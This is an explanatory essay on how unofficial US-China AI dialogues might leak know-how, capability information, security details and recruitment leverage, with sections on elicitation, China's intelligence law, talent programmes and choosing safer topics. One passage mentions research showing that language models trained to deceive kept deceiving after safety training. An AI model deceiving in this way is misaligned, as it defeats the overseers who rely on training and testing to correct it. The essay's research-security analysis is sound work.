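# Espionage, information leakage and research security in cross-border AI dialogues

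## How unofficial AI dialogues work and what could leak from them

Cross-border AI dialogues are meetings at which experts from rival states, above all the United States and China, discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most happen outside formal diplomacy. A think tank or a university invites people it trusts, they talk behind closed doors, and nothing they agree on binds a government. Supporters think the meetings help stop two powers that distrust each other from misreading each other. Critics worry that a delegation will take home technical knowledge, a sense of how far the other country's AI has come, or contacts useful to an intelligence service or a recruiter. The risk depends heavily on who attends and what they know.

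### The three tracks

Diplomats sort these contacts by how official they are. Track I is ordinary diplomacy, in which governments talk to governments. In Track 1.5, as USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, defines it, serving officials sit at the table with outside experts but take part in an unofficial capacity. Track II leaves the officials out. (The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase "Track Two" in 1981, though people had held such meetings long before.)

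In practice, official and unofficial dialogues overlap. Some private participants attend under something close to instructions from their government. Officials who don't attend can also have their ideas raised at the meetings. Sarah Beran was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council when China cut off talks between the two militaries in 2022. She recounts in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the administration used Track II meetings to float ideas for resuming those talks, then took the results back into formal channels.

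Information also flows towards governments by design. USIP advises private participants to share what they learn with officials, for example through confidential briefings and memos. A Chinese scholar who goes home and tells the foreign ministry what the Americans think has broken no rule, and the Americans do the same in Washington. The leaks that critics fear must therefore be limited to information that the speaker's government or employer wanted to keep secret, or leverage over a participant that the participant never meant to give.

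### Who convenes, attends and pays

The best-documented series pairs the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). According to CISS, the first round took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019, and each institution organises its own team of experts. The two had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The core subject is military AI. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, writes that US-China Track II talks in recent years have also covered loss of control over AI systems, AI-enabled cyber threats and biological risks.

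Most participants have security backgrounds. A former undersecretary of defense for policy said at Brookings (2025) that they had led the American delegation for the previous couple of years. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, says think tanks, scholars and retired military officers can keep Track II discussions going. At least up to 2024, the funding came from two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

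The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the nonprofit Safe AI Forum runs, instead bring together prominent AI scientists from China and the West. This difference matters a lot for leakage, because a computer scientist may know how to build the systems under discussion and a retired general almost certainly does not.

Other American organisations discuss AI through older channels. The National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR), which co-hosted the Chinese table tennis team's 1972 tour of the United States, runs several Track II series, including one on the digital economy. NCUSCR's *Consensus Agreement* (2025) shows that the October 2025 round of that series covered semiconductors, AI and mobile networks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, includes AI in a wide-ranging economic dialogue. CSIS also ran a Track 1.5 US-China dialogue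 on nuclear weapons, which the Pacific Forum later took over. The dialogue lasted from 2004 to 2019, and NTI's *Risky Business* notes that serving government and military officials attended. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that brings technologists and policymakers together, approaches the subject through its work on AI in nuclear command and control. *Before the first AI crisis*, by three of its staff (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), urges Washington and Beijing to acquire "a habit of talking".

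Some meetings outside the named series leave little public trace. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a US-China Track II meeting of AI experts in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of official talks in Geneva. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told NPR of several such discussions in Shanghai and Beijing during the summer of 2026. It is harder to find out who paid for these meetings. American foundations commonly fund exchange with China, but some of the money is Chinese. CSIS (2024), for example, thanked both the Henry Luce Foundation of New York and the China-United States Exchange Foundation of Hong Kong in connection with a project on scholarly exchange, though that project was not an AI dialogue.

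### A typical round

Convenors publish little about how they run a session, so any description of a typical one is partly a composite.

The convenor on each side invites its own participants, and the two convenors agree on an agenda. Brookings and CISS have mostly met in neutral countries, and they held their ninth round in Munich on 18 February 2024, the last day of the city's annual security conference. Other meetings take place in China. An American who flies to Shanghai carries a phone and a laptop into a country where China's security services are on home territory, and a Chinese guest in Washington has the same problem with American services.

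The sessions are closed. *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, describes the committee's own meetings as candid and off the record. Many gatherings of this sort adopt the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may take home and use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who attended. The rule gives speakers some protection from bad press, but it does not keep the information secret, as people sometimes assume.

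Privacy changes what people say. Sacks finds that participants "can talk about sensitive issues more candidly" when nobody expects a public consensus. That candour is the main reason to hold the meeting, but it also worries security officers.

Participants also talk outside the sessions, over coffee, at dinner and on the bus back to the hotel. Convenors tend to regard this time as at least as useful as the programme, and USIP counts the trust that a stable group builds over several years among the strengths of Track II. After 14 rounds, two teams know a great deal about each other, including whose opinion is influential at home and who is likely to go back into government. They stay in contact by email between rounds, often about drafts.

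Some meetings produce no public text. The National Committee's digital economy dialogue produces an agreed document that lists the delegates and makes recommendations to both governments. Brookings and CISS have published reports and a glossary of military AI terms. For the glossary, the two teams put definitions their governments had already published side by side.

### Four things a meeting could give away

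People who say that dialogues "leak" may have very different losses in mind.

Dialogues could leak technical know-how, meaning knowledge of how to build or improve an AI system. The valuable part is often tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to write down and passes mainly through personal contact. Suppose a researcher from an American laboratory, while explaining why a safety test gave misleading results, mentions how the team rescued an unstable training run. Hearing this might save a Chinese engineer at the table weeks of work. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses this danger as proliferation, meaning the spread of knowledge about how to build AI with offensive or dual-use abilities (those that serve both civilian and military, or both beneficial and harmful, ends). Know-how can leak only if the speaker has it and the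 listener can use it, and neither is true in a meeting of former diplomats.

Participants can reveal how capable their country's AI is without sharing any technical know-how. IAPS calls this "unintended capabilities disclosure" and notes that governments may have security reasons to keep their level of offensive and dual-use AI confidential. For example, in a session on cyberattacks against hospitals, an American who has seen an unreleased model might remark that the threat is no longer theoretical. The other side would learn that the capability exists, though not how it works, which would be useful to a government deciding what to fund. A sudden refusal to discuss a subject that was open the year before could be nearly as informative.

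This sort of loss is hard to distinguish from success. R. David Edelman, an American participant in the Brookings series, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that one purpose is to help each side understand "where this technology is headed". Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials have made a similar case for official talks, saying they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. So both sides come partly to learn about capabilities, and whether a disclosure counts as leakage depends almost entirely on whether it was unintended.

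Details of security arrangements are a narrower target. They include who can reach a company's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it), how staff monitor their systems, and what the monitoring misses. These details can easily come up in a discussion of loss of control. A participant trying to be helpful may describe what happened when a model misbehaved in testing, including which alarms went off and how long staff took to stop it. That account can help someone plan a theft as well as inform safety researchers elsewhere.

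The last thing at risk is information about people: who works on what, who feels undervalued, who has money trouble or a sick parent abroad. A young researcher might complain over dinner about being passed over for promotion, then receive a generous offer of a visiting post some months later. The offer might come from an intelligence officer, a talent recruitment programme (a state-backed scheme to attract scientists and engineers, or their knowledge, from abroad), or a university that simply wants to hire a good scientist. Nobody gave away a secret at the meeting, and any harm would come later. Such complaints are more useful to a recruiter than names and job titles, which are rarely sensitive because convenors often publish them. Edelman and Xiao even shared a stage at a United Nations conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026 to talk about their supposedly quiet dialogue.

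### Loss through the agenda and loss through attendance

Some of these losses come from what the organisers put on the programme, but others can occur whatever the topic. A border guard or a hotel burglar can copy a participant's laptop and may get files unrelated to any session. A friendly stranger at the reception can practise elicitation, which means drawing out information in ordinary conversation without revealing the purpose. Someone can also approach a participant six months later through a message on a professional networking site.

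Leaks that come from attending a dialogue and leaks that come from its agenda need different remedies. A convenor can remove a technical topic from the agenda and a participant can leave their laptop at home, but neither measure addresses both kinds of leak. Much of research security (measures that protect research, data and researchers from theft, coercion or misuse by foreign states) concerns attendance, whereas arguments among AI policy specialists tend to concern the agenda, so settling those arguments may still leave information exposed. Facts about people leak almost entirely through attendance.

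Agendas may also be moving towards more sensitive topics. Comparing published definitions reveals very little, but Chinese experts have recently asked for more. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao proposes technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University lists model-evaluation methods and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Such exchanges would probably improve safety more than another glossary would, but they would also bring the discussion closer to information that laboratories guard.

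### The diplomatic setting in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments held one official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in *From Geneva* because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. For the next two years, almost all dialogue between the two countries on AI was unofficial.

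Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York, where officials discussed AI alongside trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that within a week both governments had announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another dialogue in November.

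Nobody has said publicly which incidents would count. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Earlier hotlines do not inspire much confidence. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not get their Chinese counterparts to answer. If the new channel works, every message on it will disclose something about what a system did and how its owners noticed.

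Bessent has since described an agenda more technical than most of what the unofficial security dialogues have published. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which mentions no separate session of the new dialogue. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The two presidents expect to meet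 again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

All this has gone on amid open accusations of theft. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. Distillation means training one AI model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The agencies added that the Chinese government probably knew. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that China called the charge groundless. Twelve days later, Bessent and He met in New York.

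## The view that the meetings help intelligence services and talent recruiters

China's intelligence services want to know what American AI companies know. Critics of the dialogues argue that a closed meeting among friendly scholars brings those services close to people who can tell them. This argument doesn't depend on any participant being a spy.

### Who has made the argument

Few critics have discussed AI dialogues in particular, and most of those who have were not referring to private Track II meetings. Shortly after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said of the planned AI talks between the two governments that he saw "the likelihood that it would involve intellectual property theft", Semafor reported. Two other senators in the article were more open to the talks. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, wanted to see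 the details first, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported them.

According to Fox News (2026), Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, called it "crazy" for Senator Bernie Sanders to host Chinese experts on an AI panel, given China's history of espionage and intellectual property theft. That concern fits this panel poorly, because Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that the Chinese speakers joined online and that the event was broadcast live to the public, so a spy could have watched it without attending. Fox News also reports that Representative Pat Harrigan and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to giving China a say in how America governs AI, which is a concern about influence rather than secrets.

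The most relevant complaint came from inside the White House. In the spring of 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, hosted a closed Track II meeting in Singapore, where a Chinese think-tank representative pressed officials of Anthropic, the American AI company, for access to its Mythos model. Anthropic had declined to release Mythos publicly because it was so good at finding software flaws. Anthropic refused the request. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that National Security Council officials were alarmed and that US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

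As far as anyone has said, nothing leaked in Singapore. An open request that meets an open refusal isn't espionage, and a country worried about its banks has decent reasons to want a tool that finds holes in their software. But the episode does support two of the critics' premises. People from a leading laboratory do attend these meetings, and a Chinese participant may well arrive with an errand from the government. (The Americans learned something too, namely what Beijing wanted.)

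Western security agencies have written far more, almost all of it about academic contact or online recruitment in general. On 3 June 2026 the domestic security services of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint bulletin, according to WiredGov's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026). The bulletin, available as the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, lists academics and think-tank employees among the people Chinese military intelligence tries to recruit. Beijing has repeatedly called such claims "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat*. Older British guidance for academics, CPNI's *Trusted Research*, describes conferences as an easy way for a hostile service to reach researchers. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025),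 from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), which leads American counterintelligence, lists an invitation to speak at an international conference as a possible approach.

Former officials have given Congress similar warnings. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, testified in July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, would today be looking at "frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). A month earlier, David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House committee on China that Beijing had used America's open universities to recruit scientists who later gave it critical advantages in AI and other fields, Legis1 reports. Neither man mentions dialogues in the published accounts.

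The case against the dialogues is mostly an inference from these general warnings, though a reasonable one. The agencies worry about foreign hosts who cultivate a well-connected expert over several years and ask for private views. A Track II series on AI involves the same thing, with guests who have served in government or who work alongside the people building the models. If the agencies are right about conferences, a dialogue is probably no safer unless its topics are less sensitive.

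### From a first conversation to a paid report

Suppose an American who used to test models at an AI company and now works at a think tank flies to Shanghai for a two-day dialogue.

An intelligence service first has to notice this person, and the meeting barely helps, because public delegate lists and professional networking sites already supply names. The Five Eyes services describe an online scheme in which Chinese officers pose as consultants, advertise for a foreign-policy analyst, and rank the CVs they receive by the applicant's likely access to sensitive information.

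A meeting helps much more with assessing what someone has access to and what might motivate them. NCSC says that foreign services use seemingly routine contact to judge both a person's access and the chance of recruiting them. The American's CV shows a departure from the company in 2025, but an hour at dinner might also reveal that two former teammates still call every week and that the think-tank job pays half as much. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave politicians similar advice in October 2025. The UK government's *MI5 issues guidance on countering espionage and interference* describes patient relationship-building by people who value insider knowledge as well as classified documents.

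Another concern is elicitation. An FBI brochure lists about two dozen elicitation techniques, and several seem well suited to use on academics. One is to say something false and wait for the expert to correct it. Another, called bracketing, is to offer a high and a low figure so that the target supplies the true number in between. For example, someone at a dialogue might remark that a certain training run must have taken three to six months, and an American participant might reply that it was nearer two. The American would have given the figure without being asked a question, and would probably not remember the exchange.

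A single fact like this reveals little on its own. The Five Eyes bulletin explains that a service can combine even unclassified information with more sensitive reporting to form a full picture. If another delegate has mentioned when the training run began, and a trade newspaper has printed how much electricity the data centre draws, an analyst can estimate how much computation went into the model. Dialogues suit this method unusually well because a delegation brings several informed people, who stay for days and return the next year. Different hosts can put the same question to different guests, and no single guest knows everything the hosts have been told.

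According to the bulletin, the paid work usually starts with an innocuous trial report on a topic such as China's bilateral relations or international trade, the kind of report think-tank staff routinely write. The supposed client then asks for more privileged material, and the conversation moves to an encrypted app. Fees range from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report. The Government of Canada adds that recruiters may never admit whom they work for, because this lets recruits keep denying the connection, perhaps even to themselves.

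All of this can happen without a dialogue. The Five Eyes bulletin is about people whom recruiters find online, and a service that can advertise to thousands of strangers at almost no cost doesn't need a Track II meeting to start. A meeting helps the service judge a person's character better and gives it a good excuse to write afterwards. A message that mentions having met in Shanghai will get more replies than an advertisement from an unknown consultancy.

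The usual warning signs are also harder to recognize at a dialogue. NCSC tells academics to be wary when a professional contact asks for information beyond the normal business of the relationship, wants to move off official channels, or takes an unusual interest in their work. At a dialogue, people exchange private phone numbers on the first morning, and they come because they are interested in each other's work. American or Chinese participants who reported every such sign would end up reporting the other country's whole delegation.

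### China's National Intelligence Law

Many Western participants have known their Chinese counterparts for years and trust them, often with good reason. Security officials respond that a counterpart's sincerity is irrelevant. In April 2026 NCSC published a bulletin on "non-traditional collectors". According to the summary in Clemson University's *Research Security News*, these are academics, students and business people who may have no direct relationship with an intelligence service but still gather information that serves a foreign government's goals.

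China's National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, is the main reason for thinking that any Chinese scholar could be called on to help the intelligence services. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to ask for that help. Under Article 28, someone who obstructs their work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

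A professor might attend a dialogue in good faith and have a pleasant talk with a young American engineer. Six months later, an officer could visit the professor's university and ask for an introduction to the engineer. Vetting before the dialogue would not have revealed any such plan, because the professor had none at the time. If the professor agrees, the secrecy duty in Article 7 forbids warning the engineer.

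Lawyers disagree about how far the law compels people. Murray Scot Tanner argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that it marked a shift "from defense to offense", because earlier Chinese laws had obliged citizens to help catch spies and this one might oblige them to help with spying. China's foreign ministry replies that critics quote Article 7 and leave out Article 8, which requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect human rights and the legitimate interests of individuals. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, also argued in detail to American regulators in 2018 that Chinese law gave the government no power to order a manufacturer to plant spying equipment.

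Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, answered them in 2019. His main point was that the text hardly matters, since a company that received such an order would have no independent court in which to fight it. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, came to a related conclusion in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024), which is that Western commentators overstate the wording but the Chinese state has plenty of other ways to apply pressure.

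For dialogues, Clarke and Daum seem to have the stronger argument. A Chinese academic depends on a state university for salary and promotion, and often for permission to travel, so an intelligence officer who wants a favour may never need to cite a statute. The CIA can also call an American scholar after a trip to Beijing, but the scholar can decline to talk and keep their job.

The law probably has little effect on what Beijing learns from the sessions, because Chinese participants brief their government anyway. It matters more afterwards, when the state might want to use a friendship formed there.

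### Talent programmes and the "malign" category

Intelligence services seek information from people who stay where they are, while talent programmes recruit the scientists themselves, or secure a good share of their time. NCSC also counts as talent programmes schemes that a foreign government or institution funds only indirectly, and ones that recruit students. The best-known programme was China's Thousand Talents Plan. Joining such a programme is not in itself illegal, as NCSC acknowledges, and many countries that are under no suspicion run schemes to bring scientists home.

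Congress created a narrower category, the "malign foreign talent recruitment program", in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. To count as malign, a programme must have a sponsor in a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) or on certain government lists. It must also offer the recruit something of value in return for conduct that the Act names, such as transferring intellectual property without permission, hiding the arrangement from an employer, or recruiting other people into the programme. "Something of value" includes honorary titles and free foreign travel as well as cash. The Department of Energy, which funds much of America's physical science, bars participation in these programmes, and Clemson University warns its staff to look for such terms in any foreign offer.

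A dialogue is not a talent programme under this definition, even if the Chinese host pays for the flights, because the guest has promised nothing in return. The Act also exempts international conferences and other exchanges that are open and reciprocal. A closed-door dialogue is reciprocal but not fully open, so it only partly fits this exemption.

A meeting could still help a talent programme by showing the host which guests might welcome an offer. These offers can be large. James Lewis, a physicist at West Virginia University, signed a Thousand Talents contract in 2017 that, according to NCSC, promised a salary, a research subsidy of about $573,000 and a living subsidy of about $143,000. He also had to train Chinese students. NCSC also mentions a recruitment centre in China that offered an expert at a US government laboratory $550,000 a year in research funding, plus subsidised housing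 and free schooling for the family. NCSC does not say how the recruiters first met Lewis or the laboratory expert.

### How well the recruiting works

The best evidence on results comes from a 2023 study in *Science* by Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang of the Young Thousand Talents programme, the branch for scientists under about 40. They compared scientists who had accepted its offers and moved to China with similar early-career scientists who stayed abroad, including some who had turned the programme down. Judged by earlier output, the recruits were in roughly the top 15 per cent of their peers, while those who declined were in roughly the top 10 per cent. After the move, the recruits published about a quarter more papers than the comparison group. The gain was concentrated in expensive fields and in papers with the recruit as last author, the position usually held by the head of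 the laboratory. Shi and colleagues attributed the gain to larger teams and more funding.

These results partly support the critics, because the programme attracted able people and made them more productive in China. But the recruits were overwhelmingly young Chinese scientists working abroad, who were won over by the chance to run a well-funded laboratory. The study didn't measure how they first heard of the programme, and a policy dialogue seems an unlikely route when a university can email them. China has stopped publicising Thousand Talents, though Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming was offering signing bonuses of several million yuan, particularly in semiconductors.

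The evidence on the recruitment of AI researchers is mixed. NCSC says that foreign rivals "successfully poach" American AI experts but gives no numbers. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked researchers who published at a leading AI conference, found that 28 per cent of top-tier AI researchers worked in China in 2022, up from 11 per cent in 2019. Much of that rise came from people who trained in China and stayed there. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China, while about a quarter had spent time at American institutions.

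Most elite researchers of Chinese origin who were already in America have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one six years later. These figures don't suggest that dialogues are causing large numbers of researchers to leave American laboratories. But a handful of important departures wouldn't show up in them, and losing one senior engineer who knows how to train a frontier model might matter more than fifty ordinary moves.

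The Chinese government also worries about losing people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. According to a post by Harrigan that Fox News quotes, China blocked the American company Meta from buying the AI start-up Manus in 2026 and restricted Manus's founders from leaving the country during the review.

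### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried to address this problem through prosecution. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade-secret theft whose targets came to include many academics with Chinese connections. The department ended it in February 2022.

The fullest public count is a database of the cases that Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review built in late 2021. It covered 77 cases and more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main statute against stealing trade secrets. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, but this does not mean the rest were acquitted, because many were abroad, out of reach of an American court, or still awaiting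 trial.

Cases against university researchers mostly concerned what they had failed to disclose. Both recruitment cases that NCSC describes at length fit that pattern. Lewis pleaded guilty to fraud for claiming parental leave in order to work in China, which cost the university $20,189. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to federal authorities about Thousand Talents and of failing to report income from a Chinese university. His contract allowed for up to $50,000 a month. Neither conviction was for passing secrets. Other prosecutions failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT a few months later.

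Critics of the dialogues can fairly reply that prosecutions are a poor measure of espionage. Someone who lets a number slip at dinner has usually committed no crime, and a careful agent is rarely caught. The cases therefore can't show whether the danger is small or large, even though a programme with the full powers of the FBI behind it spent years looking.

The Initiative also seems to have pushed scientists towards China. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American-based scientists of Chinese descent. Some 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group distributed the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions separately found that departures of such scientists rose by 75 per cent after the Initiative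 began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better pay in China explain some of that, but a dialogue would still be unlikely to recruit as many people. At the June 2026 hearing, John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked Congress to require evidence before investigations begin and to add safeguards against bias, according to Legis1.

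### Who in the room is worth recruiting

Most participants in the security dialogues would be odd recruits for a talent programme. Colin Kahl, who has led the Brookings delegation, is a former undersecretary of defense, not someone a Chinese university would need to set up a laboratory. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations describes the delegates to its digital economy dialogue as former officials and experts from academia, think tanks and industry. Such people are already well known, so a recruiter can find them without a meeting. Taking an undisclosed Chinese salary would also ruin reputations they spent decades building.

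Charles Lieber was a senior and very well-known Harvard chemist when he signed a contract with a Chinese talent program. In April 2025, after serving his sentence, he took a full-time post at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen. His case shows that even eminent scientists can be recruited with the offer of a new laboratory, so it is more relevant to dialogues among working AI scientists than to those among retired officials.

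The Five Eyes bulletin describes requests for paid reports that offer political and military insight, which a former official with friends still in government can supply. Seniority may therefore make a participant more attractive to an intelligence service, and the approach could look like any other offer of consulting work.

The easiest thing to get from a senior participant is probably an introduction, since professors supervise doctoral students and company executives lead teams. It is normal for a Chinese guest to ask which young people are doing good work on model evaluation, and a generous American will answer with three names and perhaps an email. Those young people are at an age when having their own laboratory would change their lives, and they don't have much reputation to lose. They won't be suspicious of a message that begins by mentioning their supervisor.

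Recruiters seem to value people who can lead them to other recruits. According to the Government of Canada, one sign of a suspicious job advertisement is an interest in using a person's network to find more recruits. The CHIPS Act treats a requirement to recruit others as one sign of a malign talent recruitment programme. Chinese intelligence had Ji Chaoqun, a student in the United States, gather information on American aerospace engineers it might recruit.

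No public evidence shows how often an AI dialogue has led to an introduction of this kind, and most would be harmless or a normal part of science. The junior colleague may not have attended the dialogue, and so probably had no security briefing about it.

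## The view that careful choice of topics keeps the risk low

Some people who take leaks seriously still want the meetings to go ahead, and think a convenor can remove much of the risk by choosing topics carefully. Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams made this case in *Topics for Track IIs*, a May 2024 brief for IAPS. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to joint technical work.

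### Two dangers that need separate checks

Guest and Williams distinguish proliferation (the spread of know-how) from unintended capabilities disclosure because a remark can cause one without the other. A convenor who screens the programme only for technical detail would miss a remark that an unreleased model can now break into a bank's computer systems.

The harms differ too. A rival could turn know-how into weapons or use it to compete economically. Proliferation might also make accidents likelier, since every extra developer able to build powerful AI is one more that might be careless. Disclosure mostly helps a rival plan. If Chinese officials learned that American AI was unusually good at cyber defence, they could spend more on attack or compete in some other field. If they learned that the AI running part of the power grid was easy to fool, they would know where to aim. (Guest and Williams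 are less sure that disclosure would speed up the race to build advanced AI, because formal models disagree.)

Some participants may disclose capabilities on purpose, believing that openness builds trust. The disclosure still counts as unintended if their government didn't want it. Others will disclose capabilities by accident while discussing something else, such as which research their company funds.

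### The safer topics

Guest and Williams sort their lower-risk topics into seven themes, three of which concern governance. At the developer level, participants can compare lessons from practices such as risk assessment before release and outside audits. The expert survey behind that list of practices seems to have covered only people at Western institutions, so Chinese participants may have others to add. At the national level, participants can discuss whether one regulator works better than several. China has mostly chosen one, while the United States and Britain have divided the work among several. At the international level, participants can debate "red lines" that no developer should cross, or whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

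People can discuss these topics for a day without needing an unpublished fact. The risk rises when someone asks which dangers regulators should tackle first, because an honest answer may draw on tests of unreleased models.

A fourth theme is how the two countries might keep dangerous AI away from third parties. Guest and Williams suggest a useful test, which is whether knowing how a safeguard works makes it easier to defeat. By that test, the two sides can safely discuss norms about what researchers should publish, but not the details of how a company guards its model weights. Guest and Williams expect these talks to reduce proliferation overall, even if a little know-how passes between the two countries. That depends on China also wanting to limit proliferation, and they concede that its position is unclear, since Beijing also insists that every country has an equal right to develop AI.

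Participants can also discuss how AI might cause a catastrophe. They can draw on plenty of published research, such as the finding that language models that researchers had trained to deceive kept deceiving after standard safety training. Describing a failure in an unreleased system would probably improve the conversation, but it would also reveal something about the system. Most of the difficult cases fall under the two remaining themes, technical safety methods and safety testing.

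Guest and Williams attach to nearly every topic on the list the condition that nobody brings in non-public information. This condition probably prevents more leaks than the choice of topic. The topic still matters because it affects how often people will be tempted to break the condition. Few participants have a secret that bears on whether China needs a second AI regulator, but in a session on why safety tests fail, the people with the most to contribute may be those with unpublished knowledge of a recent failure.

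### What questions and safeguards reveal

A participant can reveal sensitive information without stating any secret facts. If one delegate keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons, for example, the others may conclude that the delegate's country has seen its models improve at biology. They may draw a similar conclusion if they hear that a developer has begun red teaming for a particular dangerous ability, since a company is unlikely to pay for those tests unless it thinks its model might have that ability.

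Similarly, Guest and Williams warn that a sudden tightening of precautions may suggest that a developer now thinks its models are much more dangerous. Disclosing the change matters only if outsiders couldn't have seen it anyway. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 safety policy. For more dangerous models, it listed precautions that outsiders would struggle to observe, including limits on how the company's own staff could use those models. If an employee had mentioned at a dialogue that those limits had just come into force, the Chinese side would have had reason to think that Anthropic now considered its models more dangerous.

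Claude Mythos, the model that a Chinese participant asked for in Singapore, shows how public a safeguard can be. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Anthropic released a version called Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 that blocked sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. The blocks alone would have been a fair hint about where the underlying model was strong. But Anthropic had already announced what Mythos could do to software, and anyone using Fable could run into the blocks, so discussing them in a dialogue would have revealed little more.

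These inferences can also be wrong. A delegate may keep mentioning bioweapons because they are a biologist. A mistaken inference could itself do harm by persuading a government that it has fallen behind. Guest and Williams suggest that debriefing participants after a meeting might help them notice a skewed impression.

A convenor could also make such signals less informative by covering the same list of hazards in every round, so that nobody could infer anything from seeing biology on the programme. Similarly, a participant who always refuses to discuss unreleased models reveals less than one who refuses only when there is something to hide. Guest and Williams don't propose either practice, though both seem to follow from their reasoning.

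### Safety methods that make AI more useful

Many technical safety methods also make an AI system more useful or powerful, an effect called a capability externality. This complicates the choice of technical safety as a subject for scientists from rival countries, though it seems a natural one because neither side wants the other's AI to cause a disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) introduced the idea of capability externalities in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, where they urge researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities.

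The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers a model has given to the same request and choose the ones they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a separate model that predicts what people will like, then adjust the original model until its answers score well. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. It also teaches the model to do what its user wants, which makes it a better product and would make it more useful to a military hacker. Someone who shares a technique for doing RLHF well therefore helps others make models both safer and more capable.

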